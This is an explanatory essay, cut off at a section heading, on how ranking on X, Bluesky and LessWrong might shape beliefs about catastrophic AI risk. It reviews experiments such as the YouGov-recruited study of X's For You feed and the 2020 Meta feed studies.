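# Does social media platform design shape expert and public beliefs about AI risk?

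## What platforms control and which AI beliefs are at issue

Much of the argument about the dangers of AI takes place on social media platforms, which choose the posts their users see. A lot of it concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes human control. Does platform design change what researchers and the public believe about this risk?

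Some scholars hold that ranking algorithms, which order posts by the reactions they are likely to draw, change what people see and, in time, what they think. Others hold that algorithms matter little because people choose their own sources and keep their opinions however posts are ordered. A third view is that the structure of the network matters most, because who follows whom determines which opinions people see and how common those opinions look. Most of the relevant experiments measured political attitudes and few measured beliefs about AI, so all three views rely on extrapolating from politics.

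### Where people argue about AI

The people who build the most advanced AI systems meet mainly on X, formerly Twitter. In September 2026, Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* reported that they announce and pick apart new models, research papers, hires and resignations there, often before the news media cover them. Researchers from Chinese laboratories post on X to reach readers abroad, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026. They were using the site before Musk owned it. He completed his purchase of Twitter a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the people who then joined the AI race already knew one another from the site.

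These insiders are a tiny share of X's users, and X is not the largest platform of its kind. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Threads, Meta's rival service, had 141.5 million daily mobile app users in January 2026, compared with 125 million for X (cited in Axios). Bluesky, which some academics joined after leaving X, has about 1 million daily users, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The wider public also encounters discussion of AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

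X's ranking could therefore have a considerable effect on what AI researchers believe but little direct effect on most citizens. It can still affect citizens indirectly through the press. When an Anthropic researcher announced their resignation on X that September with a thread about safety, a burst of news coverage followed.

### What a platform decides

Platform design determines whether a user's feed can include strangers' posts or only posts from accounts the user follows. It also determines the order of posts. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, while engagement ranking puts first whatever the user seems most likely to like, reply to, share or watch. Platforms also suggest accounts to follow. Each suggestion a user accepts adds a link to the follow network (who follows whom), which determines whose posts can reach whom without being recommended.

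Repost buttons let readers share a post with their followers, and on some sites votes raise or lower a post's ranking for everyone. Moderators and filters remove posts or limit their reach. Platforms also differ in how they divide users into communities. X puts most conversation in one shared space, whereas Reddit splits it into thousands of topic groups with their own moderators.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher with 2,000 followers writes: "Human-level AI by 2030. I put the chance that it kills most of us at 20%. Labs should pause now."

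**On X**, the post competes for a place in the For You feed. X (2026) sets out the steps in the notes to its published code. The system collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows. To find posts by strangers, it turns the reader's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, turns each post into another such list, and retrieves the posts that match best. Someone who often likes posts about AI danger may thus receive this one without having heard of its author. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, and anything from accounts or with keywords that the reader has muted. For each remaining post a model estimates the probability of 15 reactions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report, and adds them up:

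score = Σ (weight of reaction × probability of reaction)

The formula gives positive weights to positive reactions and negative weights to hostile ones such as blocking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −20. If the researcher's alarming post has a 5% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 0.5% of a block, it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. A careful summary of a survey, with a 10% chance of a like, 0.5% of a reply and no chance of a block, scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The alarming post scores higher even though it is half as likely to be liked. The formula gives all replies the same weight, so a reader likely to reply "nonsense" raises the post's score as much as one equally likely to reply "well put".

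Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the code that X released in September 2025. That system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts per visit, discarded any older than 48 hours, and by default multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by 0.75, though X could set other values in live use. X has since rewritten the system, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a late-2026 release, reports that the weights change every few weeks. Any study of X's ranking therefore covers only the formula in use at the time.

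A reader can switch to the Following tab, which leaves out recommended posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. Social Media Today reported that since November 2025 X has ranked this tab too, using Grok, the AI model of its parent company xAI, unless the reader chooses chronological order. X also ranks the replies under a post. According to its help page, the factors include whether the author has answered, whether the reader follows the person replying, and whether that person pays for a Premium subscription, so two readers of the same warning may see different rebuttals first. Under the rules in X's *Our approach to recommendations*, certain content remains visible to the author's followers and to visitors to the author's profile, but X does not recommend it to anyone else.

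**On Bluesky**, more depends on what the reader has chosen. New users start with a feed of the accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed called Discover, according to *Taking control of your timeline*. At its launch, Discover mixed posts trending across the network with posts from followed accounts and accounts near them in the follow network, according to Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). Anyone can build and share other feeds. If the researcher adds a test-tube emoji to a post, it appears in a feed called What's Science. Willison describes another feed that recommends posts liked by people with similar likes, which one user runs from a gaming PC in a living room for $30 a month. Users can also subscribe to community-made filters, which the digital-rights group EFF describes as a second level of moderation on top of the company's own.

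Bluesky still has plenty of influence despite all this choice, because many people never change the defaults. Whom newcomers follow also matters, and Benzer (2026) conceded for the company in *What's Next at Bluesky* that its suggestions of accounts to follow still need to improve.

**On LessWrong**, a forum about reasoning where many AI safety researchers publish, the author would probably expand the three sentences into an essay. Moderators reserve the front page for posts that explain more than they persuade and that do not hang on current events, so they might well file a call for a pause as a personal blog post, which the default list omits. If the essay does reach the front page, votes take over. The forum's basic ranking formula, given in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, is

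score = karma / (age + b)^a

where karma is the sum of the votes and a and b are constants. With a = 1 and b = 2 hours, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a two-hour-old post with 40 karma scores 10, and a post 18 hours old needs 200 karma to match it. Votes are unequal. On the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors published, a newcomer's vote adds 1 point, while a strong vote from a member with 500,000 karma adds 16. A handful of established members can keep an essay in view or bury it.

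Since about 2024, the forum has also had a recommender, which supplies half of the default list for logged-in users. Its first version raised clicks by 20 to 30% in a randomly assigned test group, but the team found that it did so by recommending the most clickbait-like posts. They then made it draw half its recommendations from posts more than a year old, which reduced clicks somewhat. Earlier, when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else, the team had given posts on rationality and "world modeling" a ranking bonus.

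### Which beliefs

The researcher's three sentences express three separate beliefs. The 20% is a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The year 2030 is an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The demand that labs stop is a policy view, support for a pause. Surveys of the public often measure general concern, which is vaguer, since a person can be very concerned about AI because of jobs, faked videos or her child's homework without having thought about extinction.

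Each of these beliefs can change while the others stay the same. For example, someone might assume that a catastrophe by 2050 would require AI of a certain power. Her P(doom) is then the chance that such AI exists by 2050 multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it turns out catastrophically. If she puts these chances at 50% and 20%, her P(doom) is 10%. If rapid progress then raises the first to 80% and better methods of control lower the second to 12.5%, her timeline shortens sharply but her P(doom) is still 10%.

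Support for a pause in AI development depends on judgements beyond P(doom), such as whether rival countries would stop too. A person with a high P(doom) may oppose a pause because she expects less careful developers to take the lead, and a person who finds extinction far-fetched may support one to protect workers.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe such mixtures of views among people who work on AI. They examine two stereotyped camps, one worried about present harms such as biased decisions, the other about AI that escapes human control. The camps disagree most about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they back many of the same policy proposals. The essay draws on published statements, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common each mixture is. Bristow and colleagues also warn of sorting, in which people with cross-cutting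 views are pushed into two opposed groups. If that happens on a platform, a user may adopt a whole set of opinions after being persuaded of only one.

Sorting is different from polarization, which has two meanings. Issue polarization is growing distance between groups' opinions, as when one group's average P(doom) falls from 5% to 2% while another's rises from 10% to 30%. Affective polarization is growing dislike between groups, whatever their opinions. The same two groups could stay at 5% and 10% for years and still come to see each other as cultists and shills. A feed full of insults might well produce this dislike without changing anyone's estimate, so a study that measures only hostility cannot show whether P(doom) changed.

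### Seeing, saying and believing

Exposure is what appears on a person's screen, expression is what she posts, likes or votes for, and belief is what she thinks. Platforms record exposure and expression in detail, but they don't record belief, so researchers have to ask people what they think or infer it from what they do elsewhere.

A feed full of alarm about AI is evidence only of what people are exposed to. The alarm may come from a few very active accounts, or from a ranking formula that favours posts people argue about. Readers may scroll past it, laugh at it, or have already been worried for years. The resignation thread of September 2026 had over 100 million views, which is consistent with a large change in opinion or none.

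What people express is a better guide to their beliefs, but an unreliable one. People may share a warning to mock it. An employee of an AI company may keep quiet about a high P(doom), and an activist may overstate hers. On LessWrong, an upvote officially means "I want to see more of this", and the forum has added a separate agreement vote for comments because people can want to see more of a comment they disagree with. Treating counts of posts or likes as public opinion confuses what a platform makes visible with what its users think.

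### Telling influence from likeness

Even a perfect survey of beliefs wouldn't show what caused them. If people who follow many AI safety researchers on X gave an average P(doom) of 20% and other users gave 5%, the feed might have persuaded the followers, but it's at least as plausible that people who already feared AI chose to follow those researchers. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, produces clusters of agreement without persuasion. A shared cause can do the same, as when a circle of friends all read the same alarming paper. Statistical adjustment can help only with measured differences, such as age, education or politics.

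A randomized experiment gets around this by assigning feeds by chance. Researchers recruit users, randomly give some a changed feed, leave the rest with the usual one, and compare the groups' beliefs afterwards. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, including in their fears, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a study of political perceptions, participants used Bluesky for eight weeks. Researchers told them that the feed might or might not seem different and asked them to use the site as they normally would.

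Such a study directly measures the effect of being assigned to a feed, and some people don't keep the feed they are assigned. Suppose 60% of the people assigned to a chronological feed keep it, and average worry about AI in the whole assigned group ends up 3 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than in the comparison group. The effect of assignment is 3 points. If the feed did nothing to those who switched back, the effect on those who kept it was about 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. Comparing only the people who kept the new feed with everybody else would be a mistake, because they chose to keep it, and that choice brings back the differences between groups that random assignment removed.

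Experiments that randomize individual readers' feeds can miss some effects of ranking, which matters for the dispute over networks. When researchers change one reader's feed, her friends still see and post what they did before. If ranking works mainly by changing what authors learn to write, or by drawing journalists to certain threads, it affects both groups in the experiment, and comparing them will not reveal the effect.

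## The case that ranking algorithms change beliefs

Scholars who think ranking matters argue that its effects accumulate. An algorithm picks a few dozen posts from thousands, favouring those likely to provoke a response. On contested subjects, these tend to be the angrier posts. People who read them every day adopt some of their opinions and begin to follow the accounts that posted them. Users who post learn which tone gets likes. Each change may be small, but it happens to millions of people at once, and the journalists and officials among them spread its effects to people who never use the app.

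Researchers have tested several of these steps on X.

### How engagement ranking works

X's software fills the For You feed by gathering candidate posts, predicting the reader's reactions to each, adding up the weighted probabilities and sorting the posts by their totals. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, the software starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a later check removes some posts.

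The weights determine how much each type of reaction raises a post's ranking in the feed. Twitter first published them in 2023, when a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that the company soon replaced that list and cut the weight of a reply to 13.5. The table below applies the revised weights, which Social Media Today also listed, to the researcher's alarming post about human-level AI and to the careful summary of a survey. The probabilities in the table are invented.

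| Reaction | Weight | Alarming post: chance | Alarming post: points | Careful post: chance | Careful post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 | 1% | 0.120 | 1% | 0.120 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 4% | 0.540 | 0.5% | 0.068 |
| Reply that the author reacts to | 75 | 1% | 0.750 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
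| **Total** | | | **1.445** | | **0.408** |

The careful post is twice as likely as the alarming one to earn a like or a repost, yet it scores less than a third as much. More than half of the alarming post's score comes from a 1% chance that the reader will reply and the author will react. An author who starts arguments and joins in scores very well under these weights.

The 2023 list also gave a weight of −74 to negative reactions, such as blocking the author or asking to see fewer posts like this one. If the reader had a 1.4% chance of reacting to the alarming post in that way, it would score the same as the careful post. So the formula penalizes posts that repel people, but a post can annoy quite a few readers and still score higher.

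The sum has no term for alarm or accuracy. The alarming post scores higher because it is assumed to draw eight times as many replies. Among a group of X users who preferred to argue about survey methods, the survey would score higher under the same weights.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in X's 2026 code multiply forecasts about one reader and take no account of how many likes or reports a post already has. People often misread the weights as exchange rates. One popular claim was that a single report cancels 468 likes, because the weights are −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability matters only if its weight is very large.

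### How X's formula has changed

X now ranks all candidates with a model based on Grok, according to the notes to its published code. On 13 August 2026, X again published the weights it gives to user actions, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like still counted 0.5, but the basic weight of a reply had fallen to 5. Copying a post's link, which people often do to share it, counted 20.

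When X counts only likes and replies, the alarming post now scores 0.225 and the careful one 0.075. Suppose X also counts copied links, and the reader has a 1% chance of copying the link to the careful post and a 0.2% chance of copying the link to the alarming one. The careful post then rises to 0.275 and ranks above the alarming one, which rises to 0.265. The order changes for the same reader and the same posts because X changed which reactions it rewards and by how much.

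The August code also raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. With that bonus, the alarming post scores 0.865 and the careful one 0.35. Many people who build advanced AI presumably follow one another, so their feeds may still favor provocative posts while a casual reader's feed does not.

X kept adjusting the formula through the autumn. In Mick's reading, the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by the end of the year, and X began to label posts designed to attract replies. Predicted replies to a labelled post earn it no points, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already in force. In October Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm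 Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). That might help long, careful posts about AI, although frightening threads can also hold attention.

Published code leaves much unexplained. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions how much clarity the code brings while the role of the Grok model remains obscure. The missing training data may be a bigger gap. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, two models with the same data but different code usually behave more alike than two with the same code but different data. The weights show that X rewards replies, but not whether its model has learned that people reply to warnings about AI, so researchers have to look at actual feeds.

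### What the ranking puts on the screen

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 the researchers collected posts from the top of 806 users' ranked feeds, along with the posts that a chronological feed would have put first, and asked the users about each one. Users judged that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. They also said the political posts the algorithm chose made them feel worse about their opponents.

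Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they want by asking users whether they wanted to see each post. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, but they did not prefer its political posts. When the researchers re-sorted the posts by these stated preferences, anger and hostility declined, but the new feed may also have favoured posts from the user's own side.

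Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar result from Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues. They surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and then examined each user's For You and Following feeds. For You was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, which the algorithm treats as interest.

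This suggests that ranked feeds can also show people views they reject. Someone who finds talk of AI extinction absurd might see more of it in For You than in a feed of the accounts she follows. But warnings she reads to mock are unlikely to raise her P(doom), and they may well lower her opinion of the people who worry. Only a randomized experiment can show whether ranked feeds change opinions.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

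Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, provide the best evidence that ranking changes opinions. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023, without X's cooperation, and randomly assigned each person to the ranked For You feed or the Following feed, which was then purely chronological. They offered participants $2.50 to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey, which 4,965 did. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

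The researchers had also asked which feed people used before, so they could run two experiments at once. One compared chronological feed users who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. The other compared algorithm users who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives each group's average results at the end.

| Opinion after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
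|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three questions. The shift was 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and 7.4 points on Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations. That would move a person from the median to about the 55th percentile, which is a large shift for seven weeks of ordinary app use.

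Party loyalties and affective polarization did not change, and the estimates for both were precise and close to zero. The authors suggest that these attitudes are too firmly held to shift in a few weeks, while opinions on current events change more easily. Someone could therefore change their view of the war in Ukraine and still feel just as strongly Democratic or Republican.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. A small sample can't explain this, because that comparison had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other. The asymmetry initially surprised the researchers, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026).

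Their explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to For You then started following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. People keep seeing posts from accounts they follow even with the algorithm off.

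Gauthier and colleagues tested this by examining the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on For You. Those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, which indicates that the ranking had changed which accounts people followed. Such changes could help explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched ranking off, found no political effects.

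The pattern in the table also fits. After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm looked much like those who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had shifted its regular users years earlier and the shift had lasted. The resemblance is only suggestive, however, because the two groups differed from the start. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education, and they used X more for hard news.

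### How much weight the experiment can bear

All the positive results come from the 1,206 participants (24%) who began on the chronological feed, so the plausible range for each effect is wide. It runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 1.8 to 13 points for views of Zelensky. The evidence on whom people follow is weaker still, because only 556 of these participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

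Those 1,206 people had also chosen their feed, since For You is the default on X and using the other tab takes a deliberate step. Random assignment still makes the comparison within this group fair, so it is reasonable to conclude that the algorithm changed some opinions among people like them. It is less clear that the algorithm once did the same to the 76% who had never left the default. Perhaps people who avoid algorithmic feeds react to them more strongly because they aren't used to them.

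Gauthier and colleagues re-weighted the two groups to match in age, education and other measured traits, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still account for part of it. An experiment on people who have just joined X would separate the two explanations, because newcomers don't yet have a preferred feed or a list of accounts that the algorithm helped build.

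The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample is too small to establish this firmly. If this pattern is real, the algorithm mostly strengthened existing leanings rather than creating new ones.

The rightward direction is probably specific to the time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative. The same principle could favour the left in another country or on another platform. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform owner's preferences may also matter, but their data can't separate that effect from the effect of promoting engaging content. The finding most likely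 to hold elsewhere is that a ranked feed can shift opinions on current issues, in a direction that depends on what it promotes.

### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

Comparing two whole feeds doesn't show which posts caused an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified the posts, and for ten days the extension moved them down for some users, moved them up for others, and left them in place for comparison groups.

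Participants then rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised these ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about the same amount. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The researchers compare this change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, but this need not contradict the browser extension result, because the two teams changed different things. The extension altered little besides the position of hostile posts, whereas switching between For You and Following also swaps news for entertainment and friends for strangers. X's own ranking may have changed the amount of hostile material too little to affect people's feelings. The longer interval in Gauthier and colleagues' study could also matter,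 since a feeling that responds within ten days might return to normal within seven weeks.

Piccardi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the order of posts can change an attitude. They reordered posts within each user's own feed, without changing whom anyone followed or adding posts from elsewhere. But the attitude they measured was dislike, so their result gives no reason to expect a change in anyone's AI timeline.

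### What likes teach the people who post

Ranking could also change what people write, which experiments on readers' feeds mostly miss. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognize moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

People who received more likes and reposts than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage afterwards. The effect was small. Doubling the feedback on such a tweet predicted a 2 to 3% rise in outrage the next day. The researchers note that small effects like this can build up over time, and that a prominent user may get far more than double the usual response when an outraged tweet spreads widely.

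Tracking real users can't rule out other causes, since an infuriating week in the news could produce both more outrage and more likes for it. Brady and colleagues added two experiments in which a total of 240 people chose what to post on a simulated version of Twitter. When the simulated audience rewarded outrage, participants learned to choose it more often. They also learned the norms of their network. On real Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes, apparently because they already knew what their peers expected.

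Brady and colleagues' result suggests how ranking could influence what authors write, though they didn't study ranking itself. A formula that rewards replies shows a provocative post to more people, so it gets more likes, and the author learns to write another one. Suppose an AI researcher gets 40 likes for a thread about uncertainty in forecasts and 4,000 for "we are all going to die". She might make her next post more alarming even if her beliefs haven't changed. Her readers see only what she writes, and they may conclude that researchers have become more frightened.

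Such a loop could also change her mind, since people sometimes come to believe what they repeat in public. Brady and colleagues measured only what people expressed, so their study doesn't test whether beliefs change this way. For beliefs about AI risk, the effect on readers seems more likely. Readers could see a distorted sample of expert opinion even if no expert's private estimate changed.

### What would have to hold for AI risk

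None of these researchers asked about AI. Their results would carry over only if ranking favoured one side of the argument about AI risk. In 2023, ranking gave conservative posts an advantage, and opinions moved in that direction. Among posts about AI, those that draw the most replies may include predictions of extinction, boasts about a new model and jokes about doomsayers. If the For You feed promotes all of these, some people's P(doom) might rise and other people's fall, and the average might not change. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for algorithms that amplify both sides.

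Opinions about AI risk would also have to be at least as easy to change as opinions about Ukraine, and there is a good argument that they are easier. The opinions that shifted on X concerned current events and priorities, while attachment to a party did not change. Catastrophic AI risk is a newer subject, and party positions on it were less settled than on immigration or Trump, so fewer people had a party position to defend. Many had probably never thought about the probability of extinction, and people without a firm estimate can adopt one from a stranger who sounds confident.

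The same lack of party lines could also weaken the effect. The 2023 feed seems to have persuaded mainly people who already leaned towards its message, so someone with no leaning on AI may scroll past. Opinions formed this lightly are also easy to lose, and a cheerful product launch in April might reverse the worry a feed raised in March. We can't tell from seven weeks of data on Ukraine which of these tendencies is stronger.

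The people most exposed to the ranking of AI posts may be the hardest to persuade. About half of the posts in the 2023 experiment were political, and switching to the algorithm added roughly 3 conservative posts per 100, an increase of about 20%. If 2 in every 100 posts in a user's feed were about AI risk, a 20% increase would add one post in every 250, which is hardly enough to change anyone's view of the risk. An AI researcher with 60 such posts per 100 would see 12 more, but she has probably read the underlying papers and discussed them with colleagues, so each extra post should matter less to her.

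The results apply to some AI beliefs more than others. On X, users' policy priorities shifted, and the closest equivalent for AI is how urgent people think it is compared with other problems, or perhaps whether they support a pause. P(doom) and timelines are numerical forecasts, and none of these experiments measured anything similar. One could reasonably expect a ranked feed to make AI danger seem more pressing without expecting it to raise someone's P(doom) from 5% to 20%.

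The effect on whom people follow may carry over to AI most easily, since it doesn't depend on party politics. When someone on X becomes curious about AI, the default feed shows them the first accounts they might follow. In 2023 it showed more activists and fewer news organizations. If it does the same for AI, newcomers will follow advocates and enthusiasts before they follow reporters, and they will keep seeing those accounts whichever tab they use later. An experiment that only switches the ranking off would not detect this effect.

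## The case that algorithms matter little

Sceptics accept that ranking changes what people see but doubt that it greatly changes what they believe. Users arrive with opinions, choose many of their own sources, and also hear about the world from television, friends and party leaders. On this view, angry posts in a feed mostly reflect disputes that started elsewhere. The sceptics' evidence is again political, and much of it comes from a single American election.

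### People choose what they see

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see very little false or extremist material online, while a small minority sees a lot. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election.

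That minority mostly seeks out the material. People who watch extremist channels on YouTube are more likely than others to have already expressed racial resentment or hostile sexism, and many arrive through subscriptions or links on fringe sites. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from such channels. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, bots trained on people's viewing histories followed YouTube's recommendations and ended up with less partisan videos than those people had watched. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, a co-author of the review, calls it "very, very rare" for someone to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

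Budak and colleagues also warn against citing large numbers without the total they are part of. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. The same caution applies to the AI researcher's resignation thread of September 2026, which had over 100 million views. If each of X's 125 million daily app users sees 50 posts a day, X shows more than 6 billion posts daily, and the thread's views equal less than 2% of one day's total.

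However, an average is a poor guide to heavy users, and Budak and colleagues think the risk of harm is greatest among them. For AI risk, the heavy users include many of the people who build advanced systems. Posts about extinction might influence researchers even if most X users rarely saw them.

Choice and ranking are also hard to separate, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, because recommendations respond to users' earlier choices and influence later ones. Someone who subscribes to a channel today may have first found it through a recommendation two years ago.

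### Causes older than the platforms

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that America's political divisions have deeper causes than social media. The parties began to diverge decades before Facebook existed, after Democrats embraced civil rights and Republicans courted white voters who opposed integration. Talk radio and cable news then widened the gap.

Williams cites two studies led by Levi Boxell. In one, polarization between 1996 and 2016 grew most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. The other covered 12 countries over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States and fell in half the countries, even as social media spread through all of them.

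Williams also argues that persuasion is difficult because people judge a message by how much they trust its source and resist what contradicts their existing views. A trusted leader has a much better chance of persuading them than a stranger. For example, more than 60% of Republicans believe false claims about the 2020 election, which Donald Trump and other Republican leaders campaigned hard to spread. Political scientists call a signal from a trusted leader or party an elite cue. These cues can reach people through any medium, so someone who acts on one may never have seen it in a feed.

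The historical argument counts strongly against the claim that platforms alone caused polarization, but less against the claim that they add to it. Williams accepts that they may speed up worrying trends and help to radicalize some people. A ranked feed could also have a stronger effect in a country with two hostile parties and partisan television than in one without them. Older Americans who never open X may still be influenced by it indirectly, through a news channel whose producers use it all day.

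In a weaker argument, Williams points out that platforms run the same algorithms for liberals and conservatives, yet false beliefs are more common on the right, which would be odd if algorithms were to blame. But the same algorithm can favour one side if that side's posts draw more reactions, as conservative posts seem to have done on X in 2023.

### Three changes to the feed

Williams's best evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta's researchers helped design and run them, but the academic lead authors had final say over the analysis and text, and Meta had agreed not to block publication. In three of the experiments, the researchers changed volunteers' feeds for three months and surveyed their political attitudes.

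Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which led them to use the platforms less. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by CSMaP, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group.

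On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content than the algorithmic feed. Yet after three months, users of the two feeds did not differ significantly in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same lead researchers removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. Reshares are the main way posts go viral, and removing them cut the political news in the feed by more than half. Participants knew less about current events as a result, because reshares had brought them reliable reports as well as dubious ones. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

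*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that echo chambers polarize people in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the feeds of a randomly chosen half ranked all posts, political or not, lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, these participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the other group. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources with the opposite leaning.

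The table compares the Facebook feeds in the three experiments. "Untrustworthy" refers to sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation.

| Feed | Share from like-minded sources | Share from the opposing side | Untrustworthy content, compared with the usual feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 69% more |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 31% less |
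| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% | 28% less |

Nyhan and colleagues made by far the largest change to the political mix, but it had no measurable effect on any of their eight main measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones that remained, which supports the sceptics' view of users.

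This null result is informative because the study was large enough to detect small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. They also tested for effects in particular groups, such as people with little political knowledge or very one-sided feeds. None of these 272 tests was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

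Political advertising seems to have had as little effect. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks. They detected no effect on political knowledge or polarization among 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters, so the ads may have reached few people who still needed persuading.

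### Leaving the platform altogether

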